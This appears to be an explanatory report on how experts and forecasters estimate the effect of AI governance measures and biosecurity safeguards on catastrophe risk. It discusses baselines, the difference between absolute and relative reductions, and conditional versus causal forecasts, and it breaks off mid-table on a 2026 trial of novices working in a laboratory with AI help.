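# Expert estimates of how AI governance measures change the risk of catastrophe

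## What does it mean to estimate a policy's effect on catastrophe risk?

An estimate of how a policy changes the risk of an AI catastrophe compares how likely people think a catastrophe would be with the policy and without it. There have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate these probabilities, so researchers ask specialists and experienced forecasters. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study of large language models (LLMs) and bioweapons, collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. One question was roughly how likely people would be to cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000, if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. The forecasters were also asked how likely this would be if, in the same world, the most capable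 AI models had to stay proprietary and be protected against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its refusals), and the major economies made sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% without the safeguards and 0.4% with them.

An elicitation is a structured procedure for getting people to state beliefs like these, often as probabilities. The 1.25% is the baseline, meaning the estimated risk in a world without the measure, given whatever else respondents assume about that world. Both numbers are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given that some stated thing happens. The difference between two conditional forecasts does not necessarily equal the effect of the policy itself.

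The choice of baseline matters even within this study. The institute's baseline is 0.3%, the median expert's forecast for 2028 with nothing stipulated about AI capabilities or safeguards. The safeguards remove about two-thirds of the risk when measured from 1.25%, but the risk with both the dangerous capability and the safeguards in place is still slightly above 0.3%.

The safeguards in that question come as a package. Much of the wider debate concerns measures that a government could adopt singly, and five of them recur:

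- Licensing would forbid companies to train or release the most capable models without a regulator's permission.
- Compute reporting would oblige companies to tell a government when they use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model.
- Evaluation and audit mandates would require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to let outsiders check their safety practices.
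- Open-weight restrictions would limit the publication of a model's trained parameters, which anyone can otherwise download and run, and which the developer cannot call back.
- A pause would halt or forcibly slow the development of the most capable systems, with a scope and length that differ from one proposal to the next.

### Absolute and relative reductions

If *p₀* is the baseline risk and *p₁* is the risk with the measure in place, the absolute reduction is *p₀ − p₁*, in percentage points. The relative reduction is *(p₀ − p₁) / p₀*, the share of the baseline risk that the measure removes.

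A policy's effect on risk can be stated as an absolute or a relative reduction. A policy that lowers a risk from 10% to 8% reduces it by 2 percentage points, or 20% in relative terms. A policy that lowers a risk from 0.1% to 0.05% halves it, but the absolute reduction is only 0.05 points. Over 10,000 possible futures with each starting risk, the first policy would avert 200 catastrophes and the second would avert five. The relative figure shows how well a measure works against the danger it targets, but a government weighing the measure against its costs needs the absolute one. If an estimate says that a policy halves the risk but gives no baseline, the absolute reduction could be almost any size up to 50 points.

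The 1.25% and the 0.4% are each the median of a set of answers, and the difference between two medians is not necessarily the median of the individual differences. Suppose three respondents' estimates fall from 1% to 0.5%, from 2% to 0.4%, and from 10% to 9%. The median estimate falls from 2% to 0.5%, a drop of 1.5 points, but the individual reductions are 0.5, 1.6 and 1 point, with a median of 1. The typical expert on the panel may therefore have had in mind an effect somewhat larger or smaller than the 0.85 points between 1.25% and 0.4%.

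### How far apart the baselines lie

People disagree about the size of the risk even before they consider any policy. The best-documented case is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts on various global threats, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Over four stages, they wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their numbers. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' forecasts. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for the superforecasters and for the 30 or so AI experts.

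| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dies within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Suppose superforecasters and AI experts agreed that a law would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The law would lower the median superforecaster's estimate of that risk by about one percentage point and the median AI expert's by about six. They could therefore disagree about whether the law justifies its cost, even though they agree about how well it works.

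*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months of debate, neither the superforecasters nor the domain experts materially moved the other side, although the organisers gave both an incentive to share their best arguments. The forecasts closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems actually reached on four benchmarks, and the domain experts 24.6%. But across all 38 questions that had resolved by then, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views of the long-run risks, so the experts' better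 forecasts on these benchmarks are weak grounds for trusting their higher risk figures. The 2022 medians are best read as a record of how far apart the two groups stood, and the wording of a question can itself move such figures.

Estimates vary partly because people imagine different futures. In a survey after the tournament, some participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can substitute fully and cheaply for human labour, had arrived by 2070. Their estimates were higher with this assumption than without it, even though the two questions did not differ in policy. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters in this group and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts.

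A baseline estimate can also already include the effects of policy. The philosopher Toby Ord's much-cited estimate is a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the coming century, where existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that this figure already allows for the considerable effort that humanity is likely to put into reducing the risk. Anyone who subtracts the effect of mandatory evaluations from Ord's 10% may well be counting the same precaution twice. Holden Karnofsky's estimate in *We're not ready* (2023) instead assumes that developers build sufficiently advanced systems fairly soon and on something like the trajectory at the time. Under that assumption, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want)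 at anywhere from 10% to 90%, a range wider than almost any policy effect that a respondent might name.

More recent figures have not converged either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) cites the forecasting platform Metaculus, where the mean estimate of the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Individual estimates vary much more. Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), starts from the gap between the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who regards it as effectively zero. On LeCun's estimate a policy could lower the risk by almost nothing, while on Yampolskiy's it could in principle lower it by up to 99 points, though people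 that pessimistic often doubt that ordinary regulation would help much.

### Four kinds of answer

Published claims about a policy's effect on catastrophe risk take four forms: conditional probabilities, scenario comparisons, ratings (including levels of agreement), and estimates by a single researcher. They are easy to confuse because three of the four can produce a percentage.

Conditional probabilities come from studies like the one on epidemics, which ask the same people to estimate the risk with and without a named measure. Only this design directly gives the absolute and relative risk reduction from a specific policy. It is rare, probably because answering takes respondents a lot of effort and the outcome must be narrowly defined. The estimates apply only to the scenario in the question. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% assumes that half of all non-experts can make influenza in 2028, and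 it is the combined effect of model safeguards and order screening. Estimating the individual effects of closed weights, jailbreak protection and screening would require asking about each separately.

In a scenario comparison, respondents estimate the risk in two versions of the world, one with more governance than the other. The largest recent example is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which anonymous experts see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. They defined catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than the tournament's. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue as they are and add no new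 AI-specific mitigations. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures against the risks. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the mean probability of catastrophe was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with the mitigations, a relative reduction of about 44%.

Those numbers look much like the epidemic study's, but they don't refer to a specific policy. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short, because a more specific one (a share of GDP, for instance) might have anchored people on figures whose practical meaning even experts could not judge. They concede that different experts may therefore have imagined different sets of policies. One respondent may have pictured a licensing regime and another a few voluntary standards. The comparison therefore gives some idea of how much difference experts think a reasonable effort would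 make overall, but no part of that difference can be attributed to licensing, audits or any other measure listed above.

Ratings are the easiest answers to collect. An agreement survey asks how far respondents agree that a measure is good or effective, and a panel can rate dozens of measures in one sitting. The results can show which proposals have broad support and which divide people, but not how much a measure would change the probability of catastrophe. A respondent may strongly agree with a measure that she expects to cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, because it is cheap. The Delphi study also includes ratings, which have the same limit. Its experts scored how responsible various actors are for dealing with each risk, from 1 to 5, and for most risks governments, regulators and standards bodies received a median of 4 or 5. These scores show who the experts think should act,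 but not how much they expect that action to achieve.

Saeri and colleagues also had experts score the severity of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and the typical risk scored 0.44 lower with pragmatic mitigations. That fall doesn't correspond to a fixed number of lives, because the steps of the scale are very uneven. "Substantial" harm covers up to 99 casualties, while "severe" harm runs from there to a million deaths.

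Other estimates come from a single researcher, usually in an essay or an online discussion. In October 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a very good, well-implemented responsible scaling policy could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk. Such a policy is a developer's commitment to add protections, or to stop, once tests reveal certain dangerous capabilities. A tenfold cut is a relative reduction of 90%, but Christiano gave no baseline, so the absolute reduction is unclear. It would be 9 percentage points from a baseline of 10%, and 0.45 points from a baseline of 0.5%. In the discussion under the post, he explained that he was imagining international coordination to regulate AI, which goes well beyond a company's own commitment.

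Stated estimates have one advantage over panels, in that the author has usually thought about a particular policy and explained the reasoning, so others can criticize it. One commenter, for example, replied to Christiano that outcomes depend largely on how difficult it is to align AI systems, and that a pause of a few years could hardly cut the risk tenfold. The commenter forecast that a strong international treaty would reduce the risk of AI catastrophe from about 60% to about 50%, a relative reduction of 17%. Christiano's tenfold reduction would have lowered the same baseline to 6%.

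One person can also compare scenarios. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates a 7% chance of AI takeover if strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work, and a 75% chance if there is almost no dedicated effort. This 68-point difference is much larger than any effect in the Delphi study, but it reflects differences in political will, in the time available and in what the AI companies do with that time. Both estimates also rest on one person's judgement, which can change. In March 2026, the commenter who had given 60% and 50% for the treaty marked that passage as something they no longer believed.

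## What must the question specify?

An average of several people's estimates means little unless they were all estimating the same thing. Suppose a survey included the question "How likely is an AI catastrophe if the government licenses advanced AI?" Two respondents with identical views about AI could give very different answers, because the wording leaves at least five things unspecified. The table shows one way to specify them, using an invented law as an example.

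| What to specify | Vague wording | Usable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and date | "An AI catastrophe" | More than a million people die by the end of 2035 in an event to which AI contributed substantially |
| Scope | "Advanced AI" | Every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and available in the US, whoever developed it |
| Enforcement and compliance | "Licenses" | A federal agency can block a release, and developers responsible for 90% of such models comply |
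| Duration | Nothing | In force from January 2028 to the end of 2035 |
| The world without the policy | Nothing | Laws signed by the end of 2026 take effect as planned, and the US, UK and EU add no others |

### Outcome, scope, enforcement and duration

The question must specify how much harm counts as a catastrophe, because the threshold can change the answer more than tenfold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) from May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the same year was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

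Someone with a legal background might well have the lower threshold in mind. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the most capable AI models, defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A lawyer using that definition and a forecaster whose threshold was 10% of humanity could answer 60% and 3% without disagreeing about the future. The question must also specify a date. Assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's median expert put the risk of the larger catastrophe at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100, and a licensing system that takes three years to set up can hardly affect the 2030 figure.

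Respondents may also differ over whose models the policy covers. The RAISE Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that this count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, but only companies with annual revenue above $500 million must register and publish a safety framework.

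Suppose two respondents both put the baseline risk at 10%, with 6 points from the largest American companies, 2 from smaller American developers and 2 from developers abroad. Both expect a licence to halve the risk from any developer that needs one. One respondent assumes that only the largest American companies need a licence, so she puts the risk with the policy at 7%. The other assumes that every country adopts the same rule for all developers, so he puts it at 5%.

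Enforcement is just as open to interpretation. Fines under the RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.6% of revenue. One respondent may expect companies to comply anyway to protect their reputations, while another may expect some to treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Suppose full compliance would cut the risk from 10% to 6%. If the companies responsible for half of the risk ignore the law, the risk falls only to 8%. Telling respondents to assume perfect enforcement removes the ambiguity, but their answers then describe an ideal version of the law.

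"A pause" could mean almost any length of time. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, called for six months. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a workshop that the institute and Metaculus organised that year, in which one scenario had a limit on AI still in force in 2030. Someone who pictures a six-month pause may think that it merely postpones the danger and give nearly the same risk for 2100 as without it, while someone who pictures a lasting limit could reasonably halve the figure.

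The question must also specify a starting date. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large developers to undergo audits, but the requirement begins in January 2028. A forecast of the law's effect by the end of 2028 therefore covers about 30 months if counted from the signing, but only 12 if counted from when the audit requirement begins.

### Laws already in the baseline

Existing laws will keep changing the "no new policy" baseline for years. California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, has been in force since January 2026. The EU's enforcement powers under Article 93 of its AI Act date from August 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's annual audit requirement starts a year later, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a duty with no equivalent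 in California or New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers will operate their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

Suppose a survey covers a federal audit mandate. One respondent takes "without the mandate" to mean no compulsory audits anywhere, and estimates that the mandate would lower the risk from 10% to 8%. Another accounts for Illinois's audits, thinks they will already have lowered the risk to 8.5%, and estimates that the mandate would lower it to 8%. Both put the risk with the mandate at 8%, but the first respondent's estimate of its effect is four times as large as the second's.

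The baseline could also become less strict. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that two members of Congress released a draft bill in June 2026 that would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The bill would also introduce federal audits that go further than those in Illinois, because they would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate as well as whether it follows its own safety framework. A respondent who compares this bill with "existing law" has to decide whether the state laws would survive without it.

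The baseline should also include future policy, unless the question excludes it. LEAP's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, UK or EU will restrict an AI system's first release to the public for safety reasons. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Suppose a law restricting releases would cut the risk from 10% to 8%, and governments have a 50% chance of imposing equivalent restrictions without it. If those restrictions are equally likely whether the underlying danger is high or low, the baseline is 9%, and the law reduces the risk by 1 percentage point instead of 2. Using LEAP's 50% for equivalent restrictions is generous, because a single restricted release would satisfy the forecast's wording.

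Even that fairly precise wording soon proved awkward to apply. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order because the models were already out and the question concerned initial releases. A respondent who interpreted "restricting a release" more loosely would have counted it.

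### Risk if the policy passes and risk because it passes

A question can settle all five points and still not measure the policy's causal effect, which is the change in risk that the policy itself produces. The 2023 workshop illustrates why. Its participants gave a 30% chance that the US would limit the computing power used in training runs by 2025 if a moderate AI disaster happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. Many reasoned that a disaster could win support for proposals that politicians had considered too radical.

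"Moderate" was a low bar, covering any disaster that drew a public statement of concern from a head of state or senior minister of one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members. The median forecast for such a disaster by 2030 was 80%, against 2% for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. Only five or six people answered a typical question, and Aldred warns against treating the forecasts as authoritative, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction. The idea that a shock would prompt action remains common. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November 2026 midterm elections, Wiblin suggests that another shocking demonstration of what AI can do could increase willingness to act 10 or 100 times.

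To see how this affects a forecast, suppose a moderate disaster has a 50% chance of happening and, using the workshop's figures, a policy has a 30% chance of passing if it happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Suppose also that the disaster reveals AI to be more dangerous than people had hoped, so the risk of a later catastrophe is higher after it. In either case, the policy cuts the remaining risk by a quarter.

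| | After a disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the policy passes | 30% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the policy | 10% | 4% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the policy | 7.5% | 3% |

The risk would average 7% if the policy never passed and 5.25% if it always passed. The causal effect is an absolute reduction of 1.75 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 25%.

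A respondent who estimates the risk "if the policy passes" has to consider which futures those are. The policy passes after a disaster in 15% of all futures (half of 30%) and without one in 5%, so three-quarters of the futures with the policy have had a disaster. Of the futures without the policy, only about 44% have had one. The conditional forecasts are then:

- With the policy: 0.75 × 7.5% + 0.25 × 3% ≈ 6.4%
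- Without the policy: 0.4375 × 10% + 0.5625 × 4% ≈ 6.6%

Both forecasts are correct, but they differ by only a quarter of a percentage point, one-seventh of the true effect. A weaker policy that cut the risk by a tenth in both situations would look harmful, because the forecast with the policy would be 7.65%, a full point higher than the forecast without it. With these numbers, any policy that removes less than about 22% of the risk appears to increase it.

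The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, explains the distinction with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be thinner and richer and to smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death only slightly, if at all. Statisticians write P(A|B) for the probability of A in cases where B is true. Policymakers need P(A|do(B)), the probability of A if somebody makes B happen.

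A conditional forecast can also differ from a policy's effect because the decision reveals something about the people who make it. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) discusses an online market that implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Part of that gap may reflect the danger of the zone itself, and part the likelihood that leaders bold enough to declare one would take other risks too. For AI policy, the bias could run in either direction. A government that passes a strict licensing law may be unusually careful in other ways, which would make the law look better than it is. It may also have seen alarming test results that nobody else has, which would make the law look worse.

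Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed using conditional markets to govern, acknowledged in 2013 that hidden information of this kind can distort their prices. In reply to a later essay by Dynomight, he argued that prices converge on whichever conditional estimate wins the most bets, and that decision-makers should use that estimate. Even if he is right about markets, a survey respondent's answer about futures in which a law passes is not an estimate of the law's effect.

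### Three remedies

The distortion in the invented case disappears if respondents give separate answers for futures with and without a disaster. They would then report the four risks in the table, and the researcher would weight them by the overall 50% chance of a disaster to recover the fall from 7% to 5.25%. The institute's epidemic study did something similar by assuming the same AI capability with and without the safeguards. The disaster has to come before the policy, because if the question also fixed whether one happens afterwards, the answers would leave out any benefit from the policy preventing it.

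Dynomight dislikes this remedy because a researcher would have to include every factor that influences both the policy and the outcome, and exclude any that the policy itself influences. The list can be long, and just ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI forecasters could work through that many combinations, according to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. At least one company was trying something similar, but nobody had studied how well it worked.

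Another remedy is to ask about a policy imposed at random: "Suppose that a lottery on January 1, 2028 puts this law into force." A lottery's result is no evidence of whether a disaster has happened or what ministers know. The lottery can be imaginary in a survey, but it has to be real in a betting market. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely, while on 20 the bets stand and a coin flip determines the decision. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a comparable scheme for choosing which scientific studies to repeat. Each study might have the same 5% chance of selection, and winning bets on a selected study would pay 20 times as much to make up for the bets that never count.

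Governments are unlikely to decide at random whether to limit computing power. The nearest practical substitute is Hanson's proposal to count bets only when a vote is nearly tied, so that chance effectively decides the outcome. A survey could likewise ask experts to assume that a bill passes or fails by one vote, although a narrow result may itself lead to weaker compliance or early repeal, for example.

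The simplest approach is to ask for the effect directly: "By how many percentage points would this law, in itself, change the risk?" This is exactly what the researcher wants to know, but nobody can score the answer, because the law will either pass or not, and only one outcome can be observed. Institute staff were unenthusiastic about simply instructing an AI forecaster to answer the causal question, and are instead testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and observe what follows.

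### A proposal to regulate on conditional forecasts

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes using conditional forecasts to trigger regulation. A government agency or an outside body would build AI forecasters with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each forecaster would estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer carried on as planned. A high enough probability would trigger oversight, most naturally a pause on further development of frontier models. Work would resume after a human audit, once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Developers that hid information from the forecasters would face fines, loss of authorisation to train or deploy models, and criminal liability.

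Abaluck wants these forecasts to be as precise as contracts on a betting exchange. His technical appendix gives a full example with five components:

- Condition: OpenAI deploys a model called GPT-7 with general API access before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards such as refusal training, customer screening for high-risk biology queries and tiered access.
- Outcome: an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people.
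- Date: by June 1, 2029.
- Place: anywhere in the world.
- Causal role: access to GPT-7 was necessary for the incident or contributed substantially to it.

This is far more exact than most survey questions, but some gaps remain. A release in January 2028 would leave 17 months for an incident, and a release in late May only 12. Respondents must also guess which laws will be in force by then. If OpenAI omitted the safeguards because its tests had shown the model to be harmless, a low forecast would not mean that the safeguards were useless.

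Abaluck writes that forecasts of how risk would change under different regulations are in principle more relevant to decisions, but depend heavily on the details of each regulation. He thinks conditional forecasts can show that some action is necessary without showing which. He says a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action, but otherwise leaves the threshold for a shutdown to separate analysis.

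The plan depends on AI systems making good conditional forecasts, and the evidence that they can is weak. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse. The institute's staff believed that AI still trailed the top superforecasters on such questions.

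## How much would safeguards cut the risk of an AI-enabled epidemic?

Human forecasters have also answered conditional questions about specific safeguards, most fully in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 epidemic study. The study's 46 experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of these, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most had a doctorate. The 22 superforecasters were known for geopolitical forecasting.

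Participants forecast the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with no assumptions about AI, and again for each of 13 scenarios in which language models reached a particular level of ability. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. For the safeguard questions, participants instead assumed that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, and said how their forecasts would change if certain safeguards were in place. The institute reports each group's median answer, which a few extreme forecasts would barely affect.

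| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 | Equivalent to one epidemic every |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing stipulated | 0.3% | 333 years |
| AI matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% | 67 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with model safeguards and mandatory screening | 0.4% | 250 years |

Model safeguards (closed weights and protection against jailbreaks) limit the help a person can get from AI, and screening DNA and RNA orders limits access to materials. Someone who gets past the model safeguards still faces the screening. With both in place, the risk also fell back close to the baseline in the 10% scenario.

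The estimate in the second row of the table is higher than the one in the third, which is odd because matching experts on a test sounds much less dangerous than enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus. Respondents may have reasoned that an AI able to match experts would help with more than influenza, or the quarter-point difference may be noise in the answers of 46 people. If it is noise, the gap between 0.4% and 0.3% is also too small to interpret.

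### Three ways to state the reduction

The safeguards lower the median forecast by 0.85 percentage points, which cuts the AI-raised risk by 68%. Since the epidemic in question kills at least 100,000 people, that is equivalent to at least 850 expected deaths averted in 2028, provided AI has given half of non-experts this ability. The reduction is about 89% of the 0.95 points that the AI capability added to the baseline, which is why the institute concludes that the safeguards come close to cancelling the increase.

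The 89% is the least reliable of these figures. It depends on treating the 0.3% baseline as the risk without AI, but forecasters who were given no conditions for 2028 presumably allowed for some help from AI. If the risk without that help were 0.2%, the capability would add 1.05 percentage points and the safeguards would remove 81% of that. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the forecast with safeguards. If that median had been 0.5% instead of 0.4%, the share would have been 79%.

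Screening would also stop some people who never used AI, so part of the 0.85 points may come from the ordinary risk rather than from AI's contribution. But the participants' 0.3% estimate of the ordinary risk may include laboratory accidents, which neither safeguard would do much to prevent. In a later survey, the institute defined "human-caused" to include accidental as well as deliberate releases, and the 2025 participants may have understood the term the same way.

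### How much the forecasters agreed

Superforecasters and experts gave similar estimates of how AI capabilities would change the risk, and both groups thought safeguards could remove most of the increase. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters'. Participants probably had less to disagree about on the epidemic question, because it covered a single year and specified what AI could do.

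Similar group medians can hide large differences between individuals. In the later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for almost the same probability, although their outcome also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

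Suppose the AI capability and the safeguards changed everyone's forecast in the same proportions as they changed the 2025 medians. After the AI capability raised the forecasts, the safeguards would lower them by 2.8 percentage points for someone who started at 1% and by 0.014 points for someone who started at 0.005%.

The experts may not be representative either. According to *There is minimal quality data on expert concern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute invited 1,500 experts and only 3% completed the survey, perhaps because the invitation said it would take 5 to 15 hours. The post concludes that nobody should change their views much because of the results. People who already worry about AI and bioweapons are probably more willing to spend that long on a survey, so the panel's estimates of the risk may well be too high.

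The effect of self-selection on the 68% is less clear. If worried respondents gave proportionally higher numbers throughout, the relative reduction would stay the same. But some participants came from biosecurity think tanks and workshops, where DNA screening is a familiar proposal, and they may be more confident in it than other biologists. A commenter on the post wanted virologists to answer specific questions, such as ones about screening, instead of giving a single figure for their fear of pandemics. A larger survey of that kind would help check the institute's result.

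### Why there is no estimate for closed weights alone

The 0.4% in the Forecasting Research Institute's headline finding assumes a ban on open-weight frontier models. Someone who reads only the headline could easily miss this, because it describes the model safeguards only as anti-jailbreaking measures. The more detailed description adds that frontier models would have to be proprietary.

Jailbreak protection on commercial models would achieve little if an equally capable model were free to download, so there is good reason to combine it with restrictions on open models. A developer can refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious users as long as the model runs on its own servers. But as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, anyone can use and adapt an open model in private, outside any regulatory regime.

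The study gives no separate estimate for open-weight restrictions. Suppose a malicious user could get the same help from a jailbroken commercial model or an open one. Cutting off only one of these would not reduce the risk, because he would use the other, but cutting off both might remove most of it. The value of a ban on open weights could therefore be close to zero or very large, depending on how well developers protect their closed models.

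The combined figure also doesn't show how much screening contributes, because the model safeguards and screening may not be equally strong. If they were, and they worked independently, each would have to remove about 43% of the risk to remove 68% together, since the second measure acts only on the risk the first leaves.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report by one of the study's 13 authors, models the chance that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. It multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share whom nobody would stop, the rate at which such people would try, and the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic. This model helps to explain how the safeguards interact. Closed weights and jailbreak protection keep down the number of capable people and screening lowers the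 share who get through, but none of these measures changes how many people want to cause an epidemic.

Righetti estimates that, without further mitigations, the annual risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise influenza and helped them plan an attack. The number of capable people would increase about elevenfold, but the risk only about sevenfold, because he assumes that most of the newly capable people would be less inclined to try than trained biologists. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave slightly lower median estimates, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

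Righetti's calculation is the closest published one to the institute's 10% scenario, but it isn't independent confirmation because he drew partly on the same survey. He also counts smaller epidemics and leaves out states and larger groups. His 90% range around the 1.0% estimate is very wide, from 0.15% to 13%, so a package of safeguards that removed 68% of the annual risk could lower it by anywhere from 0.1 to almost 9 percentage points.

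### What if companies don't comply?

Participants had to decide for themselves how well the safeguards would work. If most imagined perfect compliance, 0.85 points is close to the most the package could achieve. If they had already allowed for poor enforcement, that figure is a forecast of what the laws would do in practice.

The difference could be large. *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics* describes a test in which most suppliers, in the US and abroad, delivered material that effective screening should have stopped. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, recommends that the US require suppliers to screen all but the shortest orders, including those from private companies, and to verify their customers. This recommendation suggests the law in the institute's scenario would be a considerable change.

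If the safeguards achieved only half of their estimated effect, the risk would fall from 1.25% to about 0.83% instead of 0.4%. If 90% of suppliers screened their orders properly, the law might deliver well under 90% of its potential benefit, because a customer refused by one supplier can try another. The same problem arises with suppliers outside the major economies, and with AI models that fall just short of the law's definition of "frontier".

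The study might also understate the effect of safeguards. Although it fixed the AI capability in advance, respondents could still have imagined that politicians adopted the safeguards because of a near miss, and therefore estimated a higher risk for that world.

### The 2026 trial of novices

The calculation depends on the premise that AI could enable half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The best direct evidence on how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory is a randomised trial published in February 2026 by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The 153 novices in the trial had eight weeks, all the necessary materials and very little instruction. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use language models from summer 2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards.

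Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict how many participants would complete all three of the trial's core laboratory tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

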